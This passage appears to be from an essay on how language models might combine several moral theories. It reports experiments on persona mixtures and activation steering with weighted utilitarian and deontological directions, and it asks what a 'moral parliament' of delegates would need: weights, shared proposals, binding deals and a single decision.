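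The switches may be smaller than they sound. The most prominent school at each step averaged fewer than 30 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch. It is also unclear how much reasoning supports the switches. By an automated measure, most had no explicit justification, but human annotators judged 94% of those they checked to be logically justified.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues came close to comparing a random draw of one outlook with a mixture of several. Six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios, either choosing freely among the five schools or following one assigned school. The assigned condition covered all five schools, so its average accuracy is the expected accuracy of drawing a school at random with equal odds.

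| | Free choice of schools | One assigned school |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Combining schools beat the draw only when the model reasoned step by step, and then by more than seven points of accuracy. This is the best evidence here that several outlooks can do more inside one answer than a character drawn alone. However, accuracy meant agreement with a benchmark's answers, which largely reflect everyday moral opinion. Most people care about both consequences and duty, so a model that combines the two will agree with them more often. The experiment didn't check whether the answers were a fair compromise between the schools.

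### What a persona mixture would need

To count as a parliament, a persona mixture would need weights set by credence, proposals that all the characters can see, deals that bind them, and one shared decision. Existing systems have some of these.

| | Weights set by credence | Shared proposals | Binding deals | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character drawn per answer | no | no | no | no |
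| Voices in a chain of thought | no | yes | no | within one answer |
| Calibrated weights (Yuan and colleagues) | yes, if the user enters them | no | no | no |
| ADEPT, the ventilator debate (Zohny) | no | fixed list | no | yes |
| Automated parliament (Ouwerx and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes |

The weights may be the easiest part to engineer. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, looked inside small models for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning share some components and then diverge. In each of these layers they found one direction associated with each theory. As the model writes, their method makes the smallest change to its internal state that satisfies

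*k*(**d** − **u**) · **h** = log(*α*ᴅ ÷ *α*ᴜ),

where **u** and **d** are the utilitarian and deontological directions, **h** is the edited state, *k* is a constant and the two *α*s are the chosen weights. For weights of 60% and 40%, the right-hand side is about −0.41. The edit fixes this quantity whatever the prompt says, so the doctor's turn of phrase can't shift it in those layers, though it may still have an effect elsewhere.

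Yuan and colleagues measured success partly by how likely the model was to continue the words "From a" with "utilitarian" rather than "deontological". A model perfectly calibrated at 60% would open with the utilitarian perspective six times in ten, which is still a random dictatorship.

Credences may also need to depend on some features of a situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade will last, and the robot has no time to work this out. They argue that utilitarianism should therefore count for less when the robot evaluates that option. This adjustment depends on how reliable a theory's guidance is, whereas a persona's weight shifts with clues about who is speaking.

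But their proposal lets the weights differ from one option to the next, whereas delegates in a parliament would have to keep the same seats for the whole motion. Suppose the insulin scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, while the patient scores 8 and 1 (these numbers are invented). If utilitarianism has half the weight for the patient but only a tenth for the insulin, the totals are 4.5 for the patient and 2.8 for the insulin, so the robot saves the patient even though the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil accept that such reversals can happen and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

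In a chain of thought, each voice can read everything the earlier ones wrote, so proposals are already visible. The options the delegates can debate also matter. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a system that scores possible actions from several moral perspectives and combines the scores, but objects that the system applies these perspectives only to the means of reaching a goal someone else has set. Delegates in that position could debate how the doctor should warn the third person but not whether she should.

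Binding deals are harder to provide, and they matter because each side does better by voting for its own favourite after the other has agreed to compromise. In a chain of thought, one voice can accept C and the next can write "Wait" and go back to A. But having one network write every part doesn't rule out a parliament. Newberry and Ord expect a person to run a parliament in her own head, and think this may be easier in practice than calculating expected choiceworthiness. She stipulates that her delegates keep their word. A developer could do something similar with a program that releases a compromise only if it scores above the draw under every theory. With 60% credence in T1, C would pass this test.

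The last requirement is a single decision that applies to everyone who brings the same question with the same credences. If the model holds a new debate in each conversation, two doctors may get different verdicts because the debates went differently. The verdict would then still depend on chance, through the debate rather than the choice of character. A developer could avoid this by running the parliament once, storing its verdict and having every character give that verdict.
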